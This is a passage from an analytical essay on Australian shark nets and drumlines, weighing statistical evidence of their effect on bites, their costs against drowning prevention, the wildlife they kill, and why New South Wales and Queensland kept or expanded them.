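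The South African figures are stronger evidence that nets reduced bites. Better hospitals can turn a death into a serious injury, but serious injuries at the resorts outside Durban also fell, from 11 to four. In the summer of Black December, five people died at the unnetted resorts south of Durban, while Durban, which already had nets, had no deaths. Deaths at those resorts stopped too when they put up nets in the 1960s. The body that publishes the resorts' figures also runs the nets, and fatal attacks tend to come in clusters. Still, the nets probably prevented bites in KwaZulu-Natal, as Cliff and Dudley of the Sharks Board maintain.

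That result may not apply to Australia, because South Africa used much more net per beach. Daryl McPhee (2012), in *Likely Effectiveness of Netting or Other Capture Programs*, a review of shark control around the world, reports that KwaZulu-Natal had 45 kilometres of nets at 44 beaches in 1992, about a kilometre per beach. A New South Wales net is 150 metres long, so one net at each of the 51 beaches would total less than eight kilometres. Fishing as heavily as KwaZulu-Natal did could plausibly remove most of the large sharks from a stretch of coast, while a single short net might not.

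McPhee judged that the New South Wales programme had reduced deaths at the big city beaches, where he counted one fatal attack since the programme began. He still advised Western Australia against nets and drumlines because of their environmental effects.

Stewart's Queensland figures are the weakest of his three sets. The earlier number seems to cover ocean beaches throughout the state, while the later one seems to cover only beaches with nets or hooks. Sharks have bitten many more people elsewhere in Queensland since 1962, so part of the apparent improvement comes from counting bites on less of the coast.

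### Netted and unnetted beaches in the same years

Comparing beaches with and without nets over the same period avoids the problem of better ambulances, which reached both. Huveneers, Blount and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for New South Wales in *Shifts in the incidence of shark bites and efficacy of beach-focussed mitigation*, using 196 unprovoked bites recorded since 1900. They could not detect any difference between netted and unnetted beaches since the 2000s. They say this is partly because bites are few and their numbers vary a lot, the same problem as in the 47-year calculation.

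The nets may also make less difference than they used to. Bites in the state increased two- to fourfold over the period, and by the 1980s surfers accounted for 79 per cent of them. Modern wetsuits let surfers go out all year, including the cold months when the nets are out of the water, and many surfers prefer remote breaks with no lifesavers. Nets set off patrolled city beaches in summer may therefore protect today's surfers less well than they protected swimmers in 1937.

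Comparisons of netted and unnetted beaches also have a weakness, because the state chose to net busy beaches near big cities. If a netted beach has five times as many people in the water as an unnetted one and the same number of bites, each person there runs a fifth of the risk. The nets, the lifesavers or a shortage of sharks could explain the difference. Comparisons could also make nets look more effective than they are, since white sharks may prefer parts of the coast that have no nets. Reliable figures for how many hours people spend in the water at each beach would help more than another decade of counting bites.

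In March 2025 the state's Threatened Species Scientific Committee, which reports to the environment minister, took a firmer line, stating that "At present there is no evidence that such actions do decrease fatalities" (quoted in Humane World for Animals Australia, 2025, formerly Humane Society International Australia). The committee added, in almost the same words as Huveneers and colleagues, that researchers could not detect differences between netted and unnetted beaches. It was probably repeating their result, so the two should not count as separate evidence. "No evidence" is also too strong. The fall in deaths after 1937 is evidence for the nets, although poor evidence because so much else changed.

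Some opponents think nets make beaches more dangerous. Humane World for Animals Australia says photographs of animals caught in the nets show bite marks from large sharks, which suggests that the catch draws predators towards the shore. Stewart replies that the nets have been trapping animals since 1937, yet no shark killed anyone at a netted Sydney beach for 88 years. This record does not rule out a small increase in risk, but it makes a large one unlikely.

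Both sides drew lessons from the death of a surfer killed by a great white on Sydney's northern beaches on 6 September 2025. AusSMC places the attack at Long Reef, and Stewart places it at neighbouring Dee Why. The state had removed its nets at the end of March that year, a month earlier than usual, to protect turtles. Stewart concedes that nobody can prove a connection between the early removal and the death but says that nobody can rule one out either. A connection seems unlikely, because the nets always come out for the winter. The only change was that they were missing in April, five months before the death, which made very little difference to a surfer's risk in September.

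### Queensland's four quiet years

In its official 2024 evaluation, KPMG counted four shark bites along Queensland's coast between January 2021 and October 2024. That is 1.04 a year, compared with 3.35 a year over the previous two decades, which looks like good news for shark control. The old rate would have produced about 12.8 bites over the same period.

Chance is unlikely to explain so few bites. If bites occur independently, the probability of four or fewer when 12.8 are expected is about 1 in 230. Clustering would raise that probability somewhat, but something probably changed.

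The arrival of nets and hooks cannot explain the drop in bites, because Queensland has had both in the water since 1962. KPMG compared two periods of shark control, and if anything, the state had less gear in the safer one. *Long term declines in the functional diversity of sharks*, a study of catch records by Henderson and colleagues, reports about 460 baited hooks and 127 nets at the programme's peak in 2007, and just over 300 hooks and 27 nets in 2020. Taken at face value, the drop in bites would suggest that removing a hundred nets made swimmers safer, which is very doubtful.

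Contractors caught about 25 per cent more target sharks a year between 2021 and 2024 than in the previous 20 years. The extra deaths may have left fewer sharks to bite people, but a bigger catch from less gear may just mean that there were more sharks. KPMG reports that shark activity was increasing and that more people were using the beaches. Both trends should have raised the number of bites, so the fall remains unexplained. Queensland closed its border to visitors from much of Australia for parts of 2021, which may have kept some people out of the water, but hardly enough to explain four years of fewer bites.

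One of the four bites happened at a beach with gear. Whether that is a good result depends on how much of Queensland's swimming takes place at those beaches. One bite in four is a good result if four fifths of the swimming happens there, but if only a quarter does, it is what we would expect from gear that had no effect.

KPMG acknowledged that it had run no statistical tests on the figures, but still concluded that the programme had helped to save lives since 1962. In May 2025 the state government called nets and drumlines "proven safety measures" when it announced more gear at more beaches. The four quiet years do not prove that the gear made beaches safer. Crediting the gear would require comparing beaches that gained it with similar beaches that did not, over the same years. The expansion could make that comparison possible if the state keeps good records of both groups.

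### Measures that researchers can test on sharks

McPhee said in Bond University's *Shark bites are on the rise* that an experiment on nets would be neither practical nor ethical, because it would leave some swimmers unprotected to see whether sharks bit them. He called the Queensland programme "an effective placebo". Devices that people wear are much easier to study because researchers can watch how sharks behave around them without waiting for an accident.

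This method is much faster. Suppose that sharks bite on half of their approaches to a target, and that a device cuts this to a quarter of approaches. By the same standards that required 47 years of bite records on each side, a researcher would need to watch about 55 approaches with the device on and 55 with it off, which might take only a good week at sea.

*Personal electric deterrents can reduce shark bites from the three species* reports tests of two Ocean Guardian products, one for divers and swimmers and one for surfboards. Both surround the user with an electric field that sharks can sense. They reduced the risk of a bite from bull, tiger and white sharks by 54 to 69 per cent. Individual sharks reacted differently, perhaps because some were more motivated than others. Sharks that researchers attract for a test may also behave differently from sharks that come across a surfer unexpectedly.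 Even so, this evidence is more direct than any for net or drumline programmes.

A device that protects its wearer may still prevent few bites nationally. Bradshaw and colleagues estimated that electronic deterrents could save at most about 1,063 Australians from being bitten by 2066, out of a projected population of more than 49 million. That maximum assumes that everyone at risk wears one and that it works as well as possible, but many surfers will not buy one or will leave it at home.

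Huveneers and colleagues found no bites at beaches in New South Wales while drones or SMART drumlines, which signal a catch so that a crew can tag and release the shark, were operating. This is convincing evidence of protection only if about three or more bites would otherwise have been expected, because with three expected bites the chance of seeing none is 5 per cent. Stewart offers a counterexample in Port Macquarie, which has drones, SMART drumlines and stations that listen for tagged sharks. A shark took a person's right foot there in August 2023, and another victim lost a leg in July 2024. Both accounts can be true, because the equipment may not have been operating when the bites happened. SMART drumlines normally fish only in daylight, and drones cannot stay in the air continuously.

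Drumlines also have to catch the right species. *SMART Drumlines Ineffective in Catching White Sharks*, a study of the surf coast in south-western Western Australia, found that acoustically tagged sharks swam in the area without taking the bait. Ordinary drumlines caught no white sharks in that state in 2014. In New South Wales, by contrast, crews using SMART drumlines off Ballina and Evans Head caught more than 200, so the same gear can perform very differently on different coasts.

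KPMG worries that catch-alert drumlines, Queensland's version, could make beaches more dangerous than traditional drumlines would. They work only by day, and 80 per cent of the animals they catch survive, compared with 35 per cent on KPMG's baseline hooks, so a released shark may come back. KPMG is assuming that killing individual sharks makes a beach safer, which Hawaii's culls did not show.

Moving sharks away may achieve as much as killing them. Sharks attacked about 47 people and killed 17 around the Brazilian city of Recife between 1992 and 2006. From 2004, crews set 20 drumlines and two 100-hook longlines four days a week, including the weekend, and later towed dangerous sharks out to sea and released them. Brazilian researchers reported that attacks fell by about 97 per cent when the crews were fishing. An effect that large is much easier to detect than a halving. However, Recife's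 problem was unusually concentrated, and the authorities banned surfing for a time, which will have reduced the number of people at risk.

The case for barriers relies least on statistics. Hong Kong enclosed its official swimming beaches in the early 1990s after sharks had killed six people, and divers inspect the nets at least twice a week. McPhee reports that sharks killed nobody there in the next two decades. Hong Kong's beaches are short and lie between rocky headlands, so an enclosure of about 500 metres can seal one off. Most Australian surf beaches are too long and too rough for that, and surfers would not want to be inside an enclosure.

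Drones help only if a pilot notices the shark and warns swimmers in time for them to get out, and murky water can hide a shark from even the best camera. Listening stations detect only tagged sharks, and bites have continued at beaches that have them. Scimex's *New-age and old school shark bite prevention strategies put to the test* describes an assessment of old and new measures for the Gold Coast, which found that a combination reduces the likelihood of bites most. A beach that used drones by day, gave surfers a discount on electric deterrents and closed at dusk would address more of the risk than any one of these measures, but nobody has yet counted bites at such a beach for long enough to say how much more.

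## What shark control cost, and whether drowning was neglected

Nobody knows how many bites nets and hooks prevent, but their cost is easier to estimate. KPMG's 2024 evaluation put spending at about 20 million Australian dollars a year in New South Wales, about 14 million in Queensland and 4.3 million in Western Australia. South Australia was paying around 700,000 for a plane to patrol its coast.

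Funding for the two larger programmes has since risen sharply. Queensland's plan for 2025 to 2029 adds 88.2 million dollars, according to a minister's written answer, Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 473* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, that would raise the state's spending to about 36 million a year. In June 2026 the NSW Government announced more than 120 million over two years, or about 60 million a year. The programme's yearly budget was 21.4 million in December 2025, according to NSW Government's *Minns Government announces $2.5 million boost to summer beach safety*.

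### What the money buys

Most of this money is spent on things other than killing sharks. Of Queensland's 14 million dollars, about 7 million went on nets and baited hooks, nearly all of it paid to the contractors who service them. The rest went on research, trials, education and administration. Nets cost less in New South Wales, where an Australian parliamentary inquiry estimated about a decade ago that they cost 1.4 million dollars a year, or about 27,000 per netted beach. The state spends far more on drones, listening stations and 305 SMART drumlines, whose crews release the sharks they catch. Western Australia, which gave up its summer drumlines after 2014, now pays for aerial patrols, signs, barriers and subsidies for personal deterrents.

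Queensland is the exception, expanding both lethal and non-lethal measures. About 60 per cent of its new money is for research, trials, education and drones. That leaves roughly 35 million dollars, presumably for nets and hooks. Under the Queensland Department of Primary Industries' *Queensland shark management plan* (2025), contractors will check and re-bait this gear every day that weather allows, instead of on 182 to 260 days a year, and will install it at more beaches. Spending on nets and hooks could more than double.

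KPMG divided what each region spent by the number of target sharks its contractors caught. The average was about 20,000 dollars a shark. Cairns spent between 60,000 and 100,000 dollars a shark, because contractors there caught only 31 target sharks in three years. Mackay spent about as much on a similar amount of gear, and its contractors caught 101.

These figures are a poor measure of safety. A low cost per shark caught may only mean that there are many sharks about, while a high cost may mean that there are few, or that the hooks are in the wrong place. KPMG classed 15 drumlines as ineffective because they had caught no target shark in ten years. They included one at Woorim, where Charlize Zmuda died in 2025, and five of the eight at Amity Point on North Stradbroke Island. Yet when researchers tracked tagged tiger and bull sharks, Amity Point stood out as a place the animals frequented,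 so most of the hooks there were missing sharks that were present.

Queensland's drones cost 2.1 million dollars in the 2023 financial year and 2.4 million in the next. Over those two years their pilots saw 5,646 sharks, of which 274 were two metres or longer. Each large shark cost 36,250 dollars to spot in the first year and 10,900 in the second, which is close to the price of catching one. But few of the sharks were dangerous. From the start of the trial in September 2020, pilots identified 23 bull sharks, one white shark and no tiger sharks. The two years' costs alone come to 187,500 dollars for each of those 24 sharks. KPMG says drones miss white and tiger sharks because these species come to the gear mostly at night, when drones do not fly.

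One advantage of drones over killing sharks is that they can be used to warn people when they are in danger. Drone pilots' sightings led to 29 beach evacuations in the two years, at a cost of about 155,000 dollars each. Most sharks that pass swimmers leave them alone, so perhaps none of the evacuations prevented a bite.

### The animals in the nets

The greater harm from nets and hooks is to animals. Queensland's gear killed an average of 362 non-target animals a year between 2021 and 2024, up from 305 a year over the previous 20 years, and KPMG called this a failure. Some of the increase may be due to reclassification, because in January 2023 the state cut its list of target sharks from 19 species to seven, and sharks dropped from the list could then count as bycatch.

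Later figures look worse. Humane World for Animals' *Adding up the numbers* (2025), a campaign group's reading of the state's data, reports 1,692 animals caught in seven months and 1,112 killed. Of those caught, 563 were target sharks, so even if all of these died, the gear killed at least 549 other animals. The new plan includes a promise to try to limit the damage to marine life, but states that "this is not a purpose of the program".

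In New South Wales, the nets catch far fewer animals and hardly any of the sharks they target. The figures below for the first season come from the NSW Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development's *Shark Meshing (Bather Protection) Program 2023/24 Annual Performance Report* (2024). Those for the second come from an AAP news report by Gramenz and Ton, *People prioritised as wildlife-killing shark nets stay*, and those for the third from Humane World for Animals' *Latest New South Wales shark net data reveals systemic under reporting*.

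| Season | Target sharks | Other animals | Share that were not targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 15 | 240 | 94% |
| 2024/25 | 24 | 199 | 89% |
| 2025/26 | 36 | 174 | 83% |

Crews released only 36 per cent of the first season's catch alive. The third season's catch included 11 threatened turtles, 10 critically endangered grey nurse sharks and two humpback whales. Five of the turtles, three of the grey nurse sharks and one of the whales died.

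How much those deaths matter depends on the species. Eastern Australia had little more than a hundred humpback whales when whaling stopped there in the early 1960s, and Queensland expected more than 40,000 to pass its coast in 2025. Drowning one is cruel but does not threaten the population. Grey nurse sharks bear at most two pups every second year, so three deaths in a season are a real loss to their population.

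The declines in large sharks are more disputed. In *Decline of coastal apex shark populations over the past half century*, Roff, Brown and colleagues (2018) used Queensland's catch records to track how many sharks the same amount of gear caught over 55 years. Catches of hammerheads, tiger sharks, white sharks and large whalers had fallen by 74 to 92 per cent.

The records cannot show how much of that the programme caused, because commercial and recreational fishers were killing sharks along the same coast throughout. Recent evidence suggests that fishing has a considerable effect on shark numbers. Shark activity increased after 2021 even though contractors were killing more target sharks, and KPMG listed reduced commercial fishing among the changes that coincided with the increase. Queensland last assessed its shark stocks in 2015 and now plans new assessments meant to estimate the programme's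 own effect.

If the gear caused most of the decline in big sharks, it did serious ecological harm, but it also did what its designers intended, and their claim to have made beaches safer becomes more plausible. If fishing caused the decline, the gear is less to blame and also less likely to have prevented bites. Opponents of culling therefore can't easily claim both that the gear caused the decline and that it made no difference to the number of big sharks near swimmers. This trade-off doesn't apply to turtles and rays, because killing them protects nobody.

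### How many deaths would pay for it

Governments routinely compare the cost of a safety measure with the lives it saves. Australia's official figure is 5.87 million dollars for each death prevented (Office of Impact Analysis, *Value of statistical life*, 2026). It represents what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay about 59 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay about 5.9 million dollars to prevent one expected death.

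Dividing a yearly budget by that figure gives the number of deaths a programme has to prevent each year to cover its cost:

| Spending | Million dollars a year | Deaths to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales nets alone | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Western Australia, whole programme | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Queensland nets and hooks alone | 7 | 1.2 |
| Queensland, whole programme to 2024 | 14 | 2.4 |
| New South Wales, whole programme to 2025 | 21.4 | 3.6 |
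| New South Wales, from July 2026 | 60 | 10.2 |

The New South Wales nets would cover their cost by saving one swimmer every four years, or every two years if wages and fuel have doubled that cost since the estimate. The objection that they waste public money is therefore weak, and the case against them has to rest mainly on the animals they kill. About 163 animals died in the nets in 2023/24. If the public would pay 10,000 dollars to save each one (an invented figure), the nets would have to save a swimmer every two years to be worthwhile, even at the original cost.

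The number of people sharks kill now is a poor guide to whether the existing nets and hooks are worth their cost, because it leaves out the deaths they prevented. In Queensland, the answer depends heavily on how many deaths that is. KPMG reports about one death a year in the state before 1962 and fewer than 0.37 a year since. On those figures alone, the programme prevents about 0.6 deaths a year, worth 3.7 million dollars, about half the cost of the nets and hooks. But Queensland has more than three times as many people as it did then. If deaths had grown with the population, there would now be about three and a half a year, and preventing three of them would be worth about 18 million dollars, more than the whole programme cost. Neither estimate accounts for better ambulances or the shift from swimming to surfing.

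The state commissioned its own economic analysis, which found positive returns from both the existing programme and an expanded one. It took into account reductions in deaths and injuries, increased tourism and environmental effects. The result cannot be more reliable than its estimates of bites prevented and tourists retained, and the evidence for both is thin.

New spending is easier to judge because it can only prevent bites that still happen. Sharks usually kill two or three people a year in Australia, but deaths have been more frequent lately. *The ISAF 2025 shark attack report* (Florida Museum), which counts unprovoked bites, records five in 2025. *Surfer killed in shark attack in Australia* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports a death near Narooma on 6 December 2026, the sixth that year. If the true average were still three, the chance of eleven or more deaths in two years would be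 about 4 per cent, so the risk may well have risen.

The Office of Impact Analysis values a year of life without a foot at 30 per cent less than a healthy year, so over a lifetime the injury counts as about three tenths of a death. The Florida Museum lists 16 people who survived unprovoked shark bites in Australia in 2025. If each had lost a foot, which overstates most of the injuries, the year's deaths and injuries together would be valued at about 58 million dollars.

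New South Wales and Queensland have raised their combined yearly spending by about $61 million. Even if the extra money prevented every shark bite in Australia, the benefits would fall slightly short of the cost in a year as bad as 2025, and well short in an ordinary year. This calculation excludes the grief of families, the trauma of rescuers, and any other help drones might give people in the water. It also excludes any reassurance, for which people in New South Wales will pay about seven dollars each a year.

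### Drowning, and the rip beside the net

Far more people drown in Australia than die from shark bites. Royal Life Saving Australia's *313 lives lost to drowning as new report highlights persistent risks* (2026) counts 313 deaths in the year to June 2026, after a record 357 the year before. Many of those people died in rivers, backyard pools and other places where shark control could not have helped them. It is fairer to compare the 151 people who drowned on the coast, or the 66 who drowned at beaches, with the half a dozen or so killed by sharks.

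Many beach drownings involve rip currents, narrow streams of water that run out to sea through the surf and carry swimmers out of their depth. *A new perspective on the Australian rip current hazard* (Brander, Dominey-Howes and colleagues, 2013) found that rips killed at least 21 people a year between 2004 and 2011, while sharks killed about one. Bushfires, floods and cyclones each killed fewer than ten a year on average. Rip deaths attract less attention than those disasters, and Brander and colleagues suggest this is partly because rips kill people one at a time. But sharks also kill people one at a time, so something else must explain the attention those deaths get, probably the horror of being bitten.

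The size of a hazard matters to a budget because a larger hazard leaves more deaths to prevent. The extra 61 million dollars would pay for itself if it prevented about ten deaths a year, which is more than all the country's shark deaths but only about one in six beach drownings.

It is unclear whether 61 million dollars could prevent ten drownings. Surf Life Saving Australia counted 154 coastal drownings in 2024/25, all outside patrolled areas or patrol times. Lifesavers do seem to keep swimmers alive, and more of them in more places, for longer hours, might save others. But the drownings were spread over a very long coastline, and they included people who were fishing from rocks or fell from boats, whom a patrol at the nearest beach would not have seen. The first few extra patrols, at busy beaches where people have drowned before, would probably be excellent value, but the hundredth might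 be no better value than a shark-spotting drone.

### Did shark money come out of lifesaving?

These numbers do not establish that fear of sharks took resources from drowning prevention. That would require evidence that a lifesaving budget fell, or that a planned patrol was cancelled, as shark spending rose.

Spending on shark control rose. About ten years ago, Queensland's programme cost 3.3 million dollars a year, and New South Wales was spending roughly 4.6 million on its nets and a new strategy combined. Together, the two states now plan to spend about twelve times as much, before adjusting for inflation.

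Drowning deaths have risen as well, and the 313 in the latest year were 10 per cent above the ten-year average. Population growth probably explains most of that increase, since Australia has about 8 or 9 per cent more people than it had in the middle of those ten years. Royal Life Saving Australia blames the rest on weaker swimming skills, an ageing population and a changing climate. Over the same period, governments made progress on a less vivid danger, the drowning of young children. Eleven children under five drowned in 2025/26, 39 per cent below the average, a fall that Royal Life Saving Australia credits to pool fences, legislation and public education.

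Some of the money for shark control also supports lifesaving. Surf Life Saving NSW flies the state's drones, and its chief executive, Steve Pearce, described the June 2026 package as the largest increase in funding the organisation had received for coastal safety. In Queensland, most drone pilots are lifeguards, and the trial paid 1.8 million dollars in wages in its 2024 financial year. The Queensland Department of Primary Industries says that drones help lifesavers find swimmers in trouble. The New South Wales drones will also cover popular surf spots that have no patrols, the kind of place where people drown.

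Pearce's organisation received the money, so he had an interest in praising it. A drone pilot who sees somebody caught in a rip at an unpatrolled beach still needs a rescuer close enough to reach them. A lifesaving service that grows by seeking shark grants may end up with more drone pilots but no more lifesavers on the beach. The NSW Government announced 380,000 dollars for coastal rescue, including beacons at unpatrolled places that give bystanders a flotation device. The extra money for shark drones was 34 million dollars, about ninety times as much. The contrast suggests that sharks get ministers' attention more easily than drowning does, although one announcement is a small part of what the state spends on lifesaving.

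Shark control and drowning prevention may also not compete directly, because their funding comes largely from different sources. Queensland runs shark control from its primary industries department, although KPMG remarked that protecting swimmers does not fit that department's vision. Lifeguards depend largely on local councils, and surf clubs on volunteers, donations and other grants. If Queensland removed its hooks, the savings would probably go to fisheries or back to the treasury. The one clear case of crowding out in KPMG's evaluation was within the programme itself, where staff spent so much time answering calls about entangled whales that they fell behind with other work.

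So the evidence supports the complaint that the states could save more lives by spending their new shark money on preventing drowning, but it does not show that shark control took money from drowning prevention. Comparing each state's lifesaving and shark budgets year by year would test that properly, and the sudden increases in shark spending in 2025 and 2026 are a good opportunity to do it.

### When dread does send people towards a larger danger

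The best-measured case of fear moving people from a small risk to a larger one comes from travel. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time and some drove instead. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) compared road deaths over the following 12 months with those in earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 extra people died. That is roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes.

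Americans were certainly flying less, and road traffic rose most on the rural interstate highways used for long trips, as one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. The size of the effect on road deaths is less certain, because it depends on how many there would have been without the attacks. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) found that the increase was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and accompanied by more citations for drink or drugs. They concluded that people were driving worse, not further. On that reading, the attacks still caused road deaths, but mainly through stress rather than through people avoiding planes.

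Bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed nearly 200 people in March 2004, and Spaniards took fewer trains for a while. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found no matching rise in road traffic or road deaths. People who gave up the train apparently did not switch to driving in the numbers Americans had.

Dread therefore causes deaths in this way only when frightened people switch to a more dangerous alternative. A swimmer who is afraid of sharks can stay on the sand, which is very safe, or go to a river instead. In 2025/26, 68 people drowned in Australian rivers and creeks. Counting visitors at popular river swimming spots in the weeks after a fatal shark bite would show how many people switch to rivers.

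## Whether measures adopted after an attack can be undone

New South Wales could physically remove its shark nets for good. Contractors already take them out every autumn, and the government could leave them in storage and pay for lifeguards instead. Yet the state still uses nets almost 90 years after the first ones went in, and the latest plan to do without a few of them collapsed the day after a fatal shark attack.

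### Three beaches in New South Wales

New South Wales had good grounds for trying to replace the nets. *NSW Shark Management Strategy and Shark Program Review* (McPhee, Blount and MacBeth, 2022), which the state commissioned, reported strong support among residents and councils for replacing the nets around Sydney with drones and SMART drumlines. In two trials on the north coast, SMART drumlines had caught 15 and 32 times as many target sharks as nets for the same fishing effort, and nearly all the animals survived. The reviewers still thought the nets had reduced bites, and they advised the state to watch for an increase in bites if it removed the nets and to be ready to respond.

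The NSW Government promised in *Summer's shark management approach announced* to consult councils about the future of the nets. Waverley, Northern Beaches and Central Coast councils each agreed to go without a net at one beach during the summer of 2025–26.

On 6 September 2025 a great white killed Mercury Psillakis, a 57-year-old surfer, at Long Reef on Sydney's northern beaches. The net-removal trial had not begun. Contractors had put the nets back five days earlier, and there was one off neighbouring Dee Why, with two SMART drumlines also in the area (Nettle, 2025, *NSW Government Suspends Shark Net Trial*). Long Reef had no net. The next day the premier, Chris Minns, suspended the trial, saying that "the right thing to do is to wait" for the official investigation.

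An investigation into one death at a beach without a net could provide very little evidence about whether three other beaches needed their nets, though few people would object to giving a grieving community a delay.

The trial could not have settled that either. McPhee and colleagues count 29 bites and other contacts at netted beaches between 2000 and about 2021, some of them by wobbegongs, bottom-dwelling sharks that seldom do serious harm. Spread over 51 beaches, that is one contact every 12 years for any three beaches. Even if removing the nets had doubled the rate, the three beaches would have had about an 85 per cent chance of a year without a contact. A summer without one would therefore have been almost no evidence about safety. A single bite, however, would probably have ended the experiment. The trial could still have shown how many turtles and rays it spared, and whether swimmers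 minded.

A second attempt became harder the next year. In January 2026 New South Wales had four shark attacks in 48 hours (Hairsine, 2026, *Australia hit by 4 shark attacks in 2 days*), and a bull shark killed a 12-year-old boy in Sydney Harbour. The state added drones at 30 more beaches from 24 January. Sharks killed three men in Western Australia and Queensland between 16 May and 6 June, according to SBS, and the attack at Coogee came a week later. No drone was flying there, but Xinhua attributes that to the beach's position near Sydney Airport's flight path, which more money would not have changed. New South Wales responded with the extra 34 million dollars for drones.

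On 1 September 2026 the nets went back in at all 51 beaches. Drones and SMART drumlines, which many councils had wanted instead of nets, now operate alongside them.

### Queensland's review and what followed

An independent evaluation advised Queensland to move away from shark control gear that harms other wildlife, but the state did the opposite. KPMG, which carried out the 2024 evaluation for the previous government, concluded that the state still needed a shark control programme. It calculated that nets killed 3.62 other animals for every target shark. It recommended trying a winter without nets, while humpback whales migrate along the coast, and running broader trials of drones and catch-alert drumlines.

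Cost was not much of an obstacle. KPMG estimated that removing 14 nets for six months would save about 57,000 dollars a year, and that replacing each net with three drumlines would cost about 50,000. Using drones instead would cost about 80,000.

In May 2025 the new government announced more nets and drumlines, and Queensland Government (2025) named seven beaches as candidates for them. The plan ruled out removing gear for any season, because Queensland has no true winter and people swim all year. An expert adviser to the programme resigned. Queensland's councils later voted 204 to 7 for a motion on alternatives during the whale migration, according to the website of Sandy Bolton, the member of parliament for Noosa.

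The minister for primary industries, Tony Perrett, later told Queensland Parliament that the government had adopted every recommendation that put human safety first. The Queensland Department of Primary Industries also had practical objections to catch-alert drumlines. In the state's trial, the catch-alert drumlines caught 53 per cent fewer target sharks than traditional drumlines, and about half of the animals that took the hook failed to set off the alert. A careful official would want these faults fixed before relying on the equipment.

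The reversal also shows that a single election can undo progress towards gentler methods. When the previous plan came out in 2021, Humane Society International welcomed it in *QLD shark management plan shows the tide is turning* as groundwork for phasing out nets and drumlines across the state.

### "Until alternatives are proven effective"

The department's main argument is that it will keep nets and traditional drumlines "until alternatives are proven effective at reducing the risk of shark attacks". Hardly any alternative could meet this condition, though it sounds like ordinary caution, and the existing nets and drumlines were never required to meet it.

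Shark bites are too rare for a trial to show whether a device prevents them. KPMG found one bite in nearly four years across 86 beaches with gear. At that rate, ten beaches would have one bite about every 33 years. If Queensland tested a new device at ten beaches throughout its four-year plan, it would most likely record no bites whether or not the device worked.

Because nobody can know whether a particular shark would have bitten anyone, the state's programme uses the number of target sharks caught as a measure of safety, and KPMG took the recent rise in the catch as a sign of continued or greater effectiveness. Drones catch nothing, so they always fail by this measure. The measure also makes it hard to tell when the old gear is failing, because a large catch suggests that the hooks are removing dangerous animals, and a small one could mean that they have already thinned the population.

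Bolton asked the minister which specific criteria would determine whether an alternative had been proven effective. In his written answer, Perrett named none and said that a framework for assessing alternatives was still in development and that he expected it "in the near future".

Officials could make the test fairer by requiring the evidence for new measures to be as good as the evidence for nets. Drones might meet that standard. At the New South Wales beaches where lifesavers tested them, McPhee and colleagues found no bites on days when drones flew, although there were bites at many of those beaches on other days or before the trials. The reviewers' conclusion that this proves drones work is too strong, because drones don't fly in bad weather, when swimmers may also stay out of the water. But the finding compares the same beaches in the same period, which the before-and-after figures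 for nets do not.

KPMG also proposed choosing metrics in advance, such as the numbers of bites at programme beaches and of other animals killed, with thresholds that would trigger a set response. The state has promised a monitoring framework, but the Queensland Government's *Queensland shark management implementation plan* lists performance measures as still to be developed.

### Who gets the blame

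A minister who removes shark nets takes a personal risk that one who keeps them does not, because newspapers would mention the missing net if a surfer then encountered a shark. McPhee and colleagues report that between 2000 and about 2021, surfers had 13 encounters with dangerous or unidentified sharks at New South Wales beaches where nets were in the water. If the nets have no effect, and removing all of them would leave that rate unchanged, a minister who removed them would still face about a 46 per cent chance of such an encounter at a formerly netted beach within a year, and about 92 per cent over a four-year term.

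A minister can defend keeping the nets more easily than removing them, because a supporter can always say that there would have been more bites without them. The state kept its nets after those 13 encounters and after a death near a net.

Blame for removing the gear may depend on what replaces it. In research for the Queensland government, participants ranked 11 ways of dealing with sharks. Education came first and drones second, while mesh nets came tenth, ahead only of doing nothing. This was a qualitative study, so the ranking is a rough guide, but it suggests that people want the government to do something about sharks and don't much mind if it isn't netting. A minister might therefore survive politically after another bite if drones had replaced the nets, but would be in trouble if nothing had.

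### Old programmes under new laws

Australia's main federal environment law, from 1999, requires a federal assessment of actions that could significantly harm threatened species, but exempts activities that were already lawful when it took effect. The New South Wales and Queensland programmes are decades older, so both were exempt from an assessment that a similar new programme might have to pass. Western Australia's drumlines failed a similar state review in 2014.

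The exemption covers what a state was already doing, but not enlarging, expanding or intensifying it. Queensland's plan acknowledges that an expansion may need federal approval, and the state is considering up to six new locations for 2026–27. It has also ordered contractors to re-bait hooks daily, which it expects will catch more sharks. A court might have to decide whether that counts as intensifying.

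The exemption for continuing programmes might also discourage a state from stopping, if officials feared that a programme they had shut down would no longer qualify. This is speculation, and New South Wales has kept its exemption despite taking its nets out every year.

Money is a weaker explanation. Queensland's contractors work in ten regions and buy fuel and supplies locally, and KPMG suggested rewriting their contracts to increase those benefits. Coastal towns might well object to losing the work, but there is no sign that contractors lobbied for the 2025 expansion, and the same boats could service other equipment. Drones may become harder to give up, because surf clubs are acquiring pilots, operating facilities and, under the New South Wales plan, buildings for automated flights.

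The success claimed for drones can't be proved either. Steve Pearce of Surf Life Saving NSW told the NSW Government that this year's patrols had "identified and prevented" more than 2,000 sharks from interacting with people. Given how few bites Australia has, almost none of those sharks would have bitten anyone even without the patrols.

### Places that stopped

Hawaii faced the same choice after its culls had ended. A tiger shark killed Martha Morrell as she snorkelled off Maui in November 1991, and another killed the 18-year-old bodysurfer Aaron Romento off Oahu less than a year later. Hawaii had six other confirmed attacks in those two years. Newspapers ran photographs of hunters holding up dead sharks, and a legislator introduced a bill to spend $200,000 on killing more, according to *A Killer Gets Some Respect* (Tennesen, 2000).

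Kim Holland, a biologist at the Hawaii Institute of Marine Biology, told people that scientists did not know whether a limited hunt could catch the sharks responsible. To find out, he and his students caught tiger sharks near Honolulu's airport and implanted transmitters in them. They tagged about 200 sharks and tracked 40. Every shark they tracked swam more than ten miles offshore within a day and stayed away for at least the next two days. The sharks returned at irregular intervals of two weeks to ten months.

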